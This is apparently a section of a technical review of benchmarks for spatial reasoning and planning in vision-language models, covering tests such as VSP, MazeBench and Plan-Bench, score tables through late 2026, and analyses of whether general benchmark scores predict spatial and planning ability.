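*11Plus-Bench* (2025) tests spatial ability with material from standardized tests for children aged 11 and over. It has 824 questions from the web and 91 that were bought from test centers and kept private, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial relation and orientation (the positions of objects), spatial visualization (turning or transforming objects mentally), and flexibility of closure (completing a partial pattern or finding a hidden shape).

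The questions are diagrams, and the answer options are pictures too. A mental rotation question might show a figure made of blocks and ask which of several drawings shows the same figure from another angle. The wrong drawings could be mirror images made of the same number of blocks, so a model could not find the answer just by listing the parts correctly.

More than half of the questions had no official answer, so three experts answered them. On private questions with official answers, the experts were right 94.5% of the time, so a few percent of the answers they supplied may be wrong.

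Three people took 402 of the questions and scored 72%, 87% and 85%. All 14 models scored far lower, and the four open models did no better than guessing. Most of the ten commercial models beat guessing when they received the question and each option as separate images. When all the pictures were on one sheet, as they would be for a child, the GPT models scored 4 points lower on average, so finding the options on the page was evidently part of the difficulty.

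Features such as the complexity of the shapes predicted fairly well which questions people would get wrong, but the models' results on individual questions looked largely random. A model with a moderate score may therefore not have mastered the easier questions.

### Six component abilities

These tests divide spatial ability differently, so their scores are hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the tasks of eight benchmarks (VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench, SITE, OmniSpatial, MindCube, STARE, CoreCognition and SpatialViz) into six abilities. The table lists the abilities and how the best models of 2025 compared with people.

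| Ability | What it involves | Best models and people, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric measurement | estimating lengths, sizes and depths | about equal on basic tasks |
| Spatial relations | positions and orientations of objects within one view | about equal on basic tasks |
| Mental reconstruction | working out a full 3D shape from limited views | GPT-5 below guessing on two subtasks |
| Perspective-taking | reasoning across different viewpoints | models up to 80 points behind |
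| Deformation and assembly | folding, unfolding and fitting parts together | models 30 to over 50 points behind |
| Comprehensive reasoning | combining these abilities over many steps | models up to 68 points behind |

The questions in the eight benchmarks have different numbers of options, so Cai and colleagues adjusted the scores for guessing:

*adjusted score* = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

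A model that guesses scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models, 43.1%, and people averaged 86.4%. The gap ranged from less than one point on CoreCognition, which also has non-spatial tasks, to 76 points on MMSI-Bench.

The models' results on their two best abilities need some qualification. People are poor at estimating distances and sizes, as the VSI-Bench results show, so matching them at metric measurement is easier than it sounds. Cai and colleagues also warn that models still did poorly on harder tasks for both abilities, such as the measurement questions in MMSI-Bench.

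The result about guessing is less certain. One of the two subtasks is MMSI-Bench's questions on appearance, on which GPT-5 had scored 36.4%, well above chance, in tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues. That subtask seems to have only 66 questions, and the two groups used different prompts. The other subtask, mental rotation of 3D shapes, fits the wider pattern, as the best model scored about 46 points lower on it than on the same task with flat shapes.

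### Scores in late 2026

The scores from 2024 and 2025 are now out of date. On MMSI-Bench, progress was slow until the middle of 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 41.9%, the same as GPT-5, and the best result in *S-Agent* (2026), published in June, was 46.4%. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 had reached 71.0%.

Some of the highest scores come from systems that give a model extra tools. In *S-Agent 2.0*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected a general coding agent to programs that rebuild the scene in 3D, outline the objects and report measurements in plain sentences. *SpaceMCP* (2026) describes a similar system. *SpatialMind* (2026) instead describes small models that specialize in spatial reasoning. The table gives the best score in each benchmark's own paper next to the best late-2026 scores from these papers.

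| Test | People | Best model in the benchmark's paper | Model alone, late 2026 | Model with 3D tools, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 79% | about 46% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 72.3% (SpatialMind-10B) | 71.8% (SpaceMCP) |
| ReVSI | | 60.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 84.2% (GPT-6) | 90.5% (S-Agent 2.0) |
| MMSI-Bench | 97% | 41.9% (GPT-5) | 71.0% (GPT-6) | 74.1% (S-Agent 2.0) |

On MMSI-Bench, the gap between people and the best model alone has shrunk from 55 points to 26. GPT-6 scored highest on camera motion (89.2%) and lowest on the relation between the camera and an object (58.1%).

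The real gap is probably larger than the roughly 7 points on VSI-Bench, because the 72.3% comes from a specialized model, and earlier models of that kind lost most of their advantage on ReVSI. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the gap is so small. Its models, trained on eight million spatial examples, scored 68.8% on VSI-Bench but only 43.3% on MMSI-Bench, barely above GPT-5's score.

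Scores for general models on VSI-Bench also depend heavily on who runs the test. *ChainSpace* (2026) reports 52.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and *ReVSI* reports 60.5%. *Space-X* (2026) reports 53.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on VSI-Bench, while Gong and colleagues report 77.0% for it on ReVSI. Errors in VSI-Bench's answer key are unlikely to explain all of that difference, because Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both tests. The two evaluations may have used different numbers of frames or allowed different amounts of reasoning.

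The ReVSI scores are probably the better guide for rooms shown on video. GPT-6 got 95.7% on direction, 87.4% on relative distance and 86.1% on routes. People scored at least 94% on the same kinds of question in VSI-Bench, so the gap seems to be around ten points or less.

The scores with tools measure something slightly different, because the software works out much of the layout and the model decides what to measure. On MMSI-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.9% in Gong and colleagues' agent without the 3D tools and 74.1% with them. Most of the remaining errors came from turning the question into a measurement. Sometimes the agent had to imagine an observer in the scene and made the observer face the wrong way. Other times it reported an object's height above the floor instead of the object's own height.

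*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a broader comparison of six leading models on material from 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on 2D spatial reasoning, where people scored 95.8%, and 89.6% on 3D and multi-view reasoning, where people scored 94.1%. The next best model scored 77.2% on the 3D and multi-view tasks. GPT-6 Astra's error in reconstructing a scene from several views was about 2.3 times that of a specialized program.

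### What MME and SEED-Bench leave out

The table compares the components of arrangement with MME's position questions and the spatial questions in the original SEED-Bench.

| Component | MME | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right within one picture | yes | yes |
| Depth | not a category | only incidentally |
| Distance in meters | no | no |
| Orientation of an object | not a category | only incidentally |
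| Change of viewpoint | no | no |
| Several images of one scene | no | no |
| Mental rotation | no | no |

Most of these gaps in SEED-Bench come from the captions and 2D bounding boxes that ChatGPT worked from. It could not calculate distances in meters from them, and they indicated which way a chair faced only if a caption mentioned it. Each image question also has only one picture. The video questions have many frames, but they are about what people do, not where things are.

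General question-answering benchmarks often include counting and locating objects but largely lack tasks that combine several viewpoints, according to *SITE towards Spatial Intelligence Thorough Evaluation* (2025).

The missing components matter because a model can be good at one and poor at another. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's results on 500 spatial questions, split into six types of about 83 questions each. The model scored 92.8% on relative position, the type closest to MME's position questions, 91.6% on depth, 72.3% on rotation, 50.0% on translation (how far or in which direction something has moved) and 27.4% on distance. With so few questions per type, each score could be off by as much as ten points, which is far too little to explain the 65-point difference between relative position and distance. Even a perfect score on MME's position questions would be weak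 evidence that a model can judge how far apart two objects are.

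## Tests that ask for a plan

In a planning test, the model has to say what someone should do in a scene, whereas a test of spatial arrangement only requires it to describe the scene. In the strictest planning tests, the model writes out the actions and a program checks whether they work. VSP is one of these, and Wu and colleagues built it because they thought broad benchmarks neglected planning.

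### VSP's mazes and blocks

VSP has about 4,400 questions, with 100 for each task at each difficulty level. The maze-planning maps range from 3×3 to 8×8 squares. A generator places the player and the goal at random, gives each remaining square a 20% chance of being a hole, and keeps only maps with a safe route. The block-planning task uses photorealistic pictures of colored blocks, and its problems need at least 1, 3, 5 or 7 moves.

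Each block problem has a starting picture and a target picture of blocks stacked on a table. A move takes the top block of a stack and puts it on another stack or on the table. In the example from VSP's prompts, the starting picture shows a purple block alone, a blue block alone, and a red block on an orange one. In the target, the blue block is on the orange one, and the red and purple blocks are alone.

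The red block has to leave the orange one, and the blue block has to take its place, so the plan needs at least two moves. The blue block can't go first, because the red one is in the way. The solution is therefore:

1. Move the red block to the table, which uncovers the orange block.
2. Move the blue block onto the orange block, which completes the target.

Seven first moves are legal and change the scene, but only one starts this two-move plan. Putting the red block on the purple one would also uncover the orange block, but the red block would then need another move to reach the table. In longer problems, a model has to predict several moves ahead which blocks will be in the way.

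In the four smaller block tasks, the model has to name the color of the block at a given position, identify the relation between two blocks, identify the written description that fits the picture, and judge whether a given series of moves is possible. The last task is a weak test of action consequence, because the model only has to say whether every move is legal, not where the blocks end up.

### The 2024 results

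GPT-4o, the best of nine models, solved 71% of the block problems that took one move, 33% of those that took three, 12% of those that took five and 3% of those that took seven. The five open models solved 8% or less of all the planning problems.

The maze scores also fell as the maps grew. The table compares them with a baseline player who ignores the holes and takes a direct route to the goal. If the goal is *d* moves away, the player crosses *d* − 1 squares before reaching it, and each is safe with a probability of 80%. The chance of success is 0.8 to the power *d* − 1, and the last column averages this over all possible positions. The baseline's true success rates are slightly higher because VSP leaves out maps with no safe route.

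| Map size | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Direct route that ignores holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 68% | 52% | 82% |
| 4×4 | 58% | 33% | 72% |
| 5×5 | 35% | 16% | 63% |
| 6×6 | 24% | 15% | 56% |
| 7×7 | 18% | 16% | 50% |
| 8×8 | 23% | 9% | 44% |

GPT-4o scored below this baseline at every size, so it would have done better by finding the player and the goal and ignoring everything else. Its low maze scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it could plan around obstacles. Its results on the smaller tasks support this interpretation. It was right 58% of the time about whether a square held a hole, where guessing gives 50%, and 67% of the time about where the player was relative to the goal.

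GPT-4o read the blocks much better than the mazes, scoring 95% on color, 90% on the relation between two blocks and 90% on choosing the right description. If it read each picture correctly 90% of the time, it would read both the start and the target correctly in about 81% of problems. The true figure is probably lower, because choosing a description is easier than producing one, but misreading alone is unlikely to explain a score of 3% on seven-move problems. In 2024 GPT-4o seems to have failed the mazes mainly because it misread them, and the long block problems mainly because it couldn't work out the moves.

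### Replacing the image with text

Wu and colleagues tested the role of perception by replacing each image with a text description of the scene. For a maze, the text listed the row and column of the player, the goal and every hole. Scores rose clearly on every task, which suggests that reading the image was a large part of the difficulty. Gemini 1.0 Pro still did poorly on the tasks that required reasoning, so perception was not its only problem.

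A model that receives the scene as coordinates doesn't have to decide which features of the picture matter or how to record them. The rise in scores with text therefore measures how much a model would gain from a perfect transcription of the scene, which is more than it would gain from better vision alone.

### Missing ability or missing practice

In the other controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained two small open models on VSP's tasks with 10,000 examples. LLaVA's score on block planning rose from 1% to 97%, while InternLM-XComposer2's rose only from 0% to 9%.

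LLaVA originally failed partly for reasons unrelated to planning. Its developers had trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words or images), and each image takes up 576, so a prompt with four images would be too long. Wu and colleagues also note that many open models had seen only one image at a time in training, while VSP's prompts mix several images with text.

What LLaVA learned from the examples is less clear, but it probably learned a general method for turning one arrangement into another, at least for small sets of blocks that look like those in the training pictures. If the pictures contain three to five blocks in six possible colors, as in the smaller tasks, there are only 4,361 distinct arrangements, and 10,000 examples with two pictures each could have covered most of them. But there are about 1.6 million ways to pair a start with a target, far too many to memorize.

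Research on text-only models supports the same conclusion. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examines language models trained on correct action sequences for such problems. After training, a linear test of a model's internal activity could distinguish legal from illegal moves, even in some cases where the model's output did not. Models trained on a wider range of situations, including random moves, learned the rules more completely.

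LLaVA's maze score rose from 5% to 60% after training, but always taking the direct route and ignoring holes would average about 61% over the six map sizes. The trained model scored 99% on questions about where the player was relative to the goal and 53% on whether a square held a hole. It scored 51% on choosing the right description of the map, about what a model would get if it could count the rows and then guessed between the two remaining options. These results fit a model that learned to walk toward the goal without seeing the holes. However, LLaVA also scored 93% on whether a series of moves was safe, which should require seeing the holes unless the move sequences contained some pattern that gave the answer away.

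So the training result supports "missing practice" for blocks and leaves the question open for mazes. LLaVA's 1% accurately reflected what a user would have got from the model at the time, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do after a modest amount of training.

### Whether models still fail simple mazes

The VSP paper reported that models "fail to generate effective plans for even simple spatial planning tasks". This is no longer true of the best models on mazes when they have time to reason.

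The newest scores on VSP's own maps come from *JUICE* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small specialized model with 2.1 billion parameters to draw a route on the map while it writes out the matching moves. Its moves reached the goal on all 100 maps at each size from 3×3 to 5×5, on 99 of 100 at 6×6, on 94 at 7×7 and on 69 at 8×8. It was not trained on the two largest sizes. These scores are far above the direct-route baseline, so the model must be locating the holes.

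*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, which provides the best evidence for general models. It has 100 core mazes of up to 13×13 squares and 10 harder ones of 20×20. It is stricter than VSP because a model gets credit only if it correctly determines whether a route exists, gives the length of the shortest one and writes out its moves. The table shows the core results from March and April 2026.

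| Model | Mazes solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 96 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning | 31 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low reasoning | 4 |

Models differ in how well they read the maze image and how well they plan a route, and MazeBench separates the two fairly well. GPT-5.4 without reasoning solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, but only one of 15 in which a quarter of the squares were walls. It could apparently see the grid but couldn't find a way through it. Claude Opus 4.7 was better at planning than at reading the images. It solved 31 mazes from the images and 90 when Rodríguez Salgado gave it the correct grid as text. If it solved 90% of the mazes it read correctly and none of the others, it read only about a third of them correctly.

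The models that could describe their reasoning all copied the maze into a text grid and then tried routes square by square. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when Rodríguez Salgado told it not to. He concludes that high scores on such mazes do not show human-like spatial understanding.

That seems right, but a model that copies the map correctly and finds a safe route has still produced a valid constrained plan, whatever its method. The method does limit what we can conclude from the result about other scenes. The search gets longer as the maze grows, and GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of the 10 mazes at 20×20. Three of those four had no route, so it found a path through only one large maze. It reached its output limit on two of the six mazes it failed, so a higher limit might have raised the score.

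Large mazes were still hard for AI models in October 2026. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 13 of 50 puzzles from a difficult set called Maze-Hard. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had solved none of the 200 they tried.

Results on block problems are less clear. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, a vision-language model proposed a correct plan in 93% of episodes with simple instructions, such as putting a red block to the left of a blue one. Models still often fail the Plan-Bench tasks that are closer to VSP's long block problems.

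### Plans for embodied tasks in Plan-Bench

*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 699 questions about the kind of decisions a robot would have to make. The questions cover spatial cognition (259), reasoning about time (210) and multi-step planning (230). Annotators wrote more than 2,500 questions and kept those that three independent reviewers all accepted. The model only has to state the plan, so errors in a robot's movements can't lower the score.

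The planning questions involve ordering actions under given constraints, packing things into containers with limited room, planning a route, and turning a starting arrangement into a target one. Most of Plan-Bench's questions are open-ended. The table shows the five commercial models.

| Model | Spatial cognition | Temporal reasoning | Multi-step planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
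| Kimi-K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Four of the five did better on planning than on spatial cognition, although planning is supposed to depend on it. This may be because some planning questions state their constraints in words, so a model can treat them partly as text puzzles. Turning on a separate reasoning phase had an effect consistent with this. In ten models that can answer with or without one, it raised planning scores by an average of 31.1 points and spatial cognition scores by 15.2.

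The overall planning score hides large differences. Kimi-K3 solved 10% of the rearrangement problems, which are the ones most like VSP's blocks, and 80% of the problems about which steps depend on which others. Qwen3.8-Max, the best model overall, solved 58% of the rearrangement problems, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved slightly more, 66%. With 50 rearrangement problems, each of these scores could be off by about 13 points, which is too little to explain the gap between Kimi-K3 and the other two models.

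Plan-Bench scores its answers less rigorously than VSP does. It has another language model compare each plan with a reference answer and notes on acceptable alternatives, instead of using a script to carry out the moves. Feng and colleagues checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them. A valid plan that the notes didn't cover could still lose credit.

### Choosing a route from video in SpatialBench

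SpatialBench tests models on the five levels that Xu and colleagues proposed, the highest of which is planning. It has 3,193 questions on 117 videos that they recorded in offices, streets, woods and underground spaces. The planning level covers route planning and choosing which command to follow based on what the video shows.

Ten of the 15 models have planning scores that are multiples of 1/112, so the level probably has about 112 questions, or 3.5% of the test. Random guessing scored 25.5%, so the questions are multiple choice, and the model chooses a plan instead of producing one. The 33 people who took the test got every planning question right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in 2025, scored 74%, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 24%, no better than chance.

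Xu and colleagues then gave each model one worked example of the same type, with its reasoning and the key frames from the video. GPT-5's planning score rose to 64%, and Qwen3-VL-235B's rose from 41% to 71%. The example probably showed these models what kind of reasoning the question called for, since one example can hardly teach a model to plan routes. If so, their first scores understated what they could do. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 67%, and that of a small model with special spatial training fell from 62% to 38%.

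### Predicting the result of a change in SpaceCast-Bench

Planning requires predicting what an action will do. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to get an envelope from under a book with a cup on top. Sliding the book would move the cup too, so the robot should move the cup first.

The test has 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes. The model gets photographs of a room and, in most questions, a description of a change the photographs don't show. It has to say how the objects would be related afterward. In 1,368 questions nothing changes. In 1,709, someone moves, rotates or removes a single object, along with anything attached to it. In the other 785, the whole layout turns.

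The relation being asked about stays the same in only 277 of the 2,494 questions that involve a change. A model that read the photographs perfectly but ignored the change would be right on about 11% of them, less than it would get by guessing. The test is therefore a good measure of whether a model can predict the consequences of an action, but it doesn't measure constrained planning, because each question already includes the action.

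People scored 87.2%, and the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. Guessing gives 25.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 22 points lower when one object changed than when nothing did, but it scored 69.4% when the entire room turned. Updating part of a scene while leaving the rest alone seems harder than turning the whole scene.

Li and colleagues also repeated the VSP comparison in a richer setting, giving six models a written description of the room's three-dimensional geometry in addition to the photographs. Scores rose by an average of 30.7 points for the commercial models and 10.9 for the general open ones. Given the layout, the commercial models could often work out the result of the change. The two models with special spatial training did slightly worse on average with the extra information.

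After training on questions made by the same method from other rooms, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 34.0% to 65.7% on SpaceCast-Bench, but its average on six other tests of spatial reasoning rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%. On MMSI-Bench, which has hand-written questions about several photographs, it gained about one point. A gain like LLaVA's on VSP's blocks can therefore be real and still bring little improvement on other tests.

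### What interaction adds

*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to act, whereas in all of the earlier tests it receives its information at the start and answers once. It has 760 tasks in eight simulated environments, including homes, city streets and 3D games. The model sees only the view in front of it, chooses an action such as moving, turning or picking something up, and then sees the result. A program checks the final state of the environment, so any method that achieves the goal counts. Trained annotators solved every task first, and a model may take up to twice as many steps as they did, plus ten.

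GPT-5 scored highest of 15 models, at 17.4%. The low scores came mainly from tasks that involve moving around. On average, the models succeeded 50.2% of the time when a task only required changing nearby objects, such as switching on a device, but 4.2% of the time when it also required finding the way to something. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones may do better.

An agent in a house has to look for its goal, remember rooms it has left, and notice when its last action failed, all while keeping track of its plan. A player in a fully visible maze never has to do the first three.

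Interaction can also make planning easier, because a model that sees the result of each move can correct its mistakes. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models each played 15 mazes containing keys, doors, switches and gates. They solved 27 of the 45 games when they chose one action at a time, 20 when they planned several steps at once, and 11 when they had to write out the entire route in advance. VSP requires the entire route, so its scores probably understate how often a model would reach the goal if it could see the result of each move. In the same trials, removing the written description of the current state cut the solved games from 27 to 5, another sign of weak perception.

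The main experiment used 50 other mazes and gave the models only images, without explaining what the objects do. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together solved 18 of 100 games. They solved none of the 70 games with a switch that opens a gate and 18 of the other 30 (60%). The paper attributes the failures with switches to the models not discovering what switches do, since a key has the same color as its door but nothing links a switch to its gate. That is plausible, but in the earlier trials a prompt that explained every mechanism did not raise the number of solved games.

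Models can struggle even with simpler step-by-step mazes. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), four lightweight models did no better than random moves on mazes of 5×4 squares or larger. In a few runs on one hard set, with twice the usual number of steps, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%.

### What an artificial maze cannot show

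A model can copy a maze into text without losing any information it needs to solve it. A 4×4 VSP map, for example, can be fully described by listing which of four contents each of its sixteen squares has. A kitchen can't be described so completely, so a planner has to decide which details are relevant before it can search for a plan. The strategy that solves 96% of MazeBench depends on someone having already made that decision by drawing the scene as a grid.

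Every move in VSP also has its intended effect, whereas a robot may drop the block it was told to lift. *Verify2Act* therefore counts such failures separately from bad plans. Actions in a maze never have side effects like the falling cup, because nothing there is attached to anything else.

Wu and colleagues add that their test uses a single style of picture, which might favor models trained on similar images. MazeBench varies the style of ten of its mazes, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved all ten, so picture style is probably a minor problem for the strongest models.

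The simplicity of mazes also has advantages. The rules are clear, the difficulty is adjustable, and a script can judge any route, so researchers could cleanly separate perception errors from search errors. A model that fails a small maze has a problem that is likely to matter elsewhere, but passing one is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere. In SpatialWorld, GPT-5 succeeded on 36.4% of the 3D games, which have simple graphics and clear rules, and on 14.4% of the tasks set in homes, streets and other realistic places.

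## Whether general scores predict spatial and planning scores

A benchmark with no planning items could still rank vision-language models correctly on planning if one general ability lies behind most of what these models can do. Universities rely on a similar pattern when they admit law students based on exams in other subjects, because students who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. If the same is true of models, everything Wu and colleagues wrote about the content of MME, SEED-Bench and MMMU could be correct and still make little difference when choosing a model.

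How good this reply is depends on how closely the scores go together. Suppose that a model's score on any test is the sum of two parts:

*score* = *loading* × *general ability* + *specific part*

A test's loading is the weight of general ability in its score, from 0 to 1. The specific part covers luck and any skill that only that test requires. If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated and every quantity is on a standard scale, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. For example, with invented loadings of 0.9 for MMMU and 0.7 for a planning test, the correlation would be 0.63. If scores also follow a bell curve, the model with the higher MMMU score would score higher on the planning test in about 72% of pairs. Researchers have to estimate real loadings from data.

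### What factor analysis finds

The usual method is factor analysis, which Charles Spearman developed in 1904 to study human mental abilities. An analyst starts with scores on many tests and looks for a small set of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce the observed correlations. If algebra scores rise and fall with geometry scores, and French scores with German scores, two factors may be enough. The calculation gives each test's loading on each factor, and the analyst names the factors by looking at which tests have high loadings.

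Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, applied this method to four models from 2023. They trained each model on 23 tasks, one at a time, and tested it on 29 tasks after each round. They also tested each model before training, for a total of 2,784 measurements (4 models × 24 versions × 29 tests). Their data therefore show which test scores improve together when a model is trained on a task, which is slightly different from whether models that do well on one test also do well on others.

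Tiong and colleagues found that scores on image captioning and question answering moved together so closely that one factor covered most of them, which they interpreted as a general ability. After subtracting its effect, they found six more factors. One covered captioning, two separated tests with written answers from multiple-choice tests, and two separated reading text from harder reasoning. They named the sixth spatial reasoning because CLEVR and VSR, two tests designed to measure it, had high loadings on that factor.

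If the sixth factor measures spatial skill, as its name implies, that skill varies partly independently of other skills, and a general score would miss the independent part. But the task that loaded most heavily on the factor was OLIVE, Tiong and colleagues' own collection of open-ended instructions, which range from naming an object to creative writing. The evidence for a separate spatial ability is therefore suggestive at best.

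MME, MMMU and SEED-Bench were not among the tasks, and none of the tasks asked for a plan. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests require, so the absence of a planning factor is not evidence about whether planning is a separate ability. The results also depended heavily on answer length. For example, two humor tests based on *New Yorker* cartoons did not share a factor, apparently because one asks for an explanation and the other for a choice.

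### General ability and model size

A dominant factor may partly reflect model size rather than general ability. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed text-only models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard factor analysis gave one factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Parameter count accounted for about 47% of the differences between models in this factor. Kearns argues that such a factor is largely a stand-in for size.

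The thesis proposes a model of the scores that includes size and converts the percentages to a log-odds scale, on which going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. This model produced two large factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A variant that converted the scores but left out size gave almost the same split, so the change of scale, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the general factor. Whether a set of tests points to one general ability can depend on how the analyst expresses the scores.

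Kearns also withheld one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of scores to forecast the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, against 3.56 for a forecast from model size alone, so scores on other tasks do help predict scores on a new one. But the error ranged from 0.08, for questions about a table of penguins, to 5.88, for a task called temporal sequences. The error for a planning test could fall anywhere in that range, and finding out would require giving the test to the models.

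### MMMU items and spatial items in MMGist

MMGist, the audit that removed items models could answer without the image, allows a more direct check. Yuan and colleagues sorted the remaining items into seven abilities. All the "expert knowledge" items come from MMMU or MMMU-Pro. The "spatial understanding" items come from EmbSpatial-Bench, which tests spatial understanding for embodied tasks, and CountBench, which tests counting. The table shows the ten closed models, which are available only through a company's own service.

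| Model | Expert knowledge | Rank | Spatial understanding | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 1 | 79.7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.4 | 2 | 79.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 3 | 63.6 | 7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 4 | 74.9 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9 | 5 | 58.2 | 9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 54.5 | 6 | 72.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.1 | 7 | 68.2 | 6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 53.8 | 8 | 74.8 | 4 |
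| GPT-5-Mini | 49.2 | 9 | 60.5 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 10 | 45.8 | 10 |

The rank correlation comes from the differences between the two ranks:

*rank correlation* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With *n* = 10 and squared rank differences that add up to 52, the rank correlation is 1 − 312 ÷ 990, or 0.68. The model with the higher knowledge score also had the higher spatial score in 35 of the 45 possible pairs. Across all 27 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the correlation is 0.80. The reply therefore has some merit, since MMMU items help predict spatial scores.

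Most of the agreement comes from the top two models and the bottom one, though. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.07, and the model with the higher knowledge score also has the higher spatial score in only 11 of 21 pairs, no better than chance. Removing the extremes usually shrinks a correlation, but this result still matters because people who compare models often have to choose between close competitors.

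Expert knowledge was also the weakest predictor of the six other abilities. The same calculation for the ten closed models gives these results:

| Ability | Rank correlation with spatial understanding |
|---|---|
| Visual perception | 0.99 |
| Visual logic | 0.96 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.93 |
| Diagrams and text reading | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.75 |
| Expert knowledge (MMMU and MMMU-Pro) | 0.68 |

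The abilities that involve the most factual knowledge rank lowest. This pattern is consistent with most of the categories sharing a general visual ability that MMMU only partly measures.

Someone who chooses a model by its score on the MMMU items, which test expert knowledge, can end up with the weaker model for spatial questions. GPT-5 scored 60.9 on expert knowledge, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with nine billion parameters, scored 32.7. On spatial understanding, Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.5 and GPT-5 scored 63.6.

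These results come from only ten models, so a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The ten models also come from only five companies, and models from the same company tend to share strengths. For instance, all three Doubao models rank higher on spatial understanding than on knowledge. MMGist kept less than a sixth of MMMU's items, so results on the full test could differ. The spatial score includes counting, which doesn't require judging where things are. None of the seven abilities is planning.

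### A second audit with the opposite result

*DatBench* made a similar comparison among 26 open models with one to ten billion parameters. Its "general" category, which includes MMMU-Pro and MMBench, correlated with mathematics at 0.76 and with chart reading at 0.90. Spatial reasoning fell into a different cluster, with text reading and diagrams, and correlated with mathematics at −0.19. The model R-4B had the highest score in mathematics (43.4%) and the lowest in spatial reasoning (11.4%).

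*DatBench* interprets the negative correlations as a sign that reasoning and perception conflict in current training. A correlation of −0.19 across 26 models is weak evidence for this, because it is compatible with no relationship. But it does seem incompatible with the 0.93 correlation between science and spatial scores in MMGist. Model size can't explain the disagreement, because the correlation is even higher, 0.97, among the nine smallest models in MMGist.

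The difference more likely comes from what the two audits count as spatial. The spatial category in *DatBench* consists of everyday photographs and scenes from driving and video monitoring. *DatBench* discarded 42% of the items, mostly because the image resolution was too low. A model that reasons well about positions could still do badly on such items because it can't make out a small, distant car. *MMGist* classifies RealWorldQA, one of the datasets in that category, as perception.

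### Training models to reason

Improving one skill and checking whether the others follow would be a stronger test of the general-ability theory than correlations, which only describe which models do well on what. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. They tested eight open models and their common base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 13 spatial benchmarks. Other groups had built the eight models by training the base model to reason step by step, and had mostly reported results on mathematics-heavy or general tests, including MMMU-Pro.

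Seven of the eight scored below the base model's average of 62.7%. The exception, Vision-G1, scored 63.3%.

| Model | Average on 13 spatial benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Vision-G1 | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model, answering directly) | 62.7% |
| ThinkLite | 62.6% |
| GThinker | 62.5% |
| TreeVGR | 61.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0% |
| ViGoRL | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model, reasoning first) | 59.7% |
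| Vision-R1 | 58.9% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9% |

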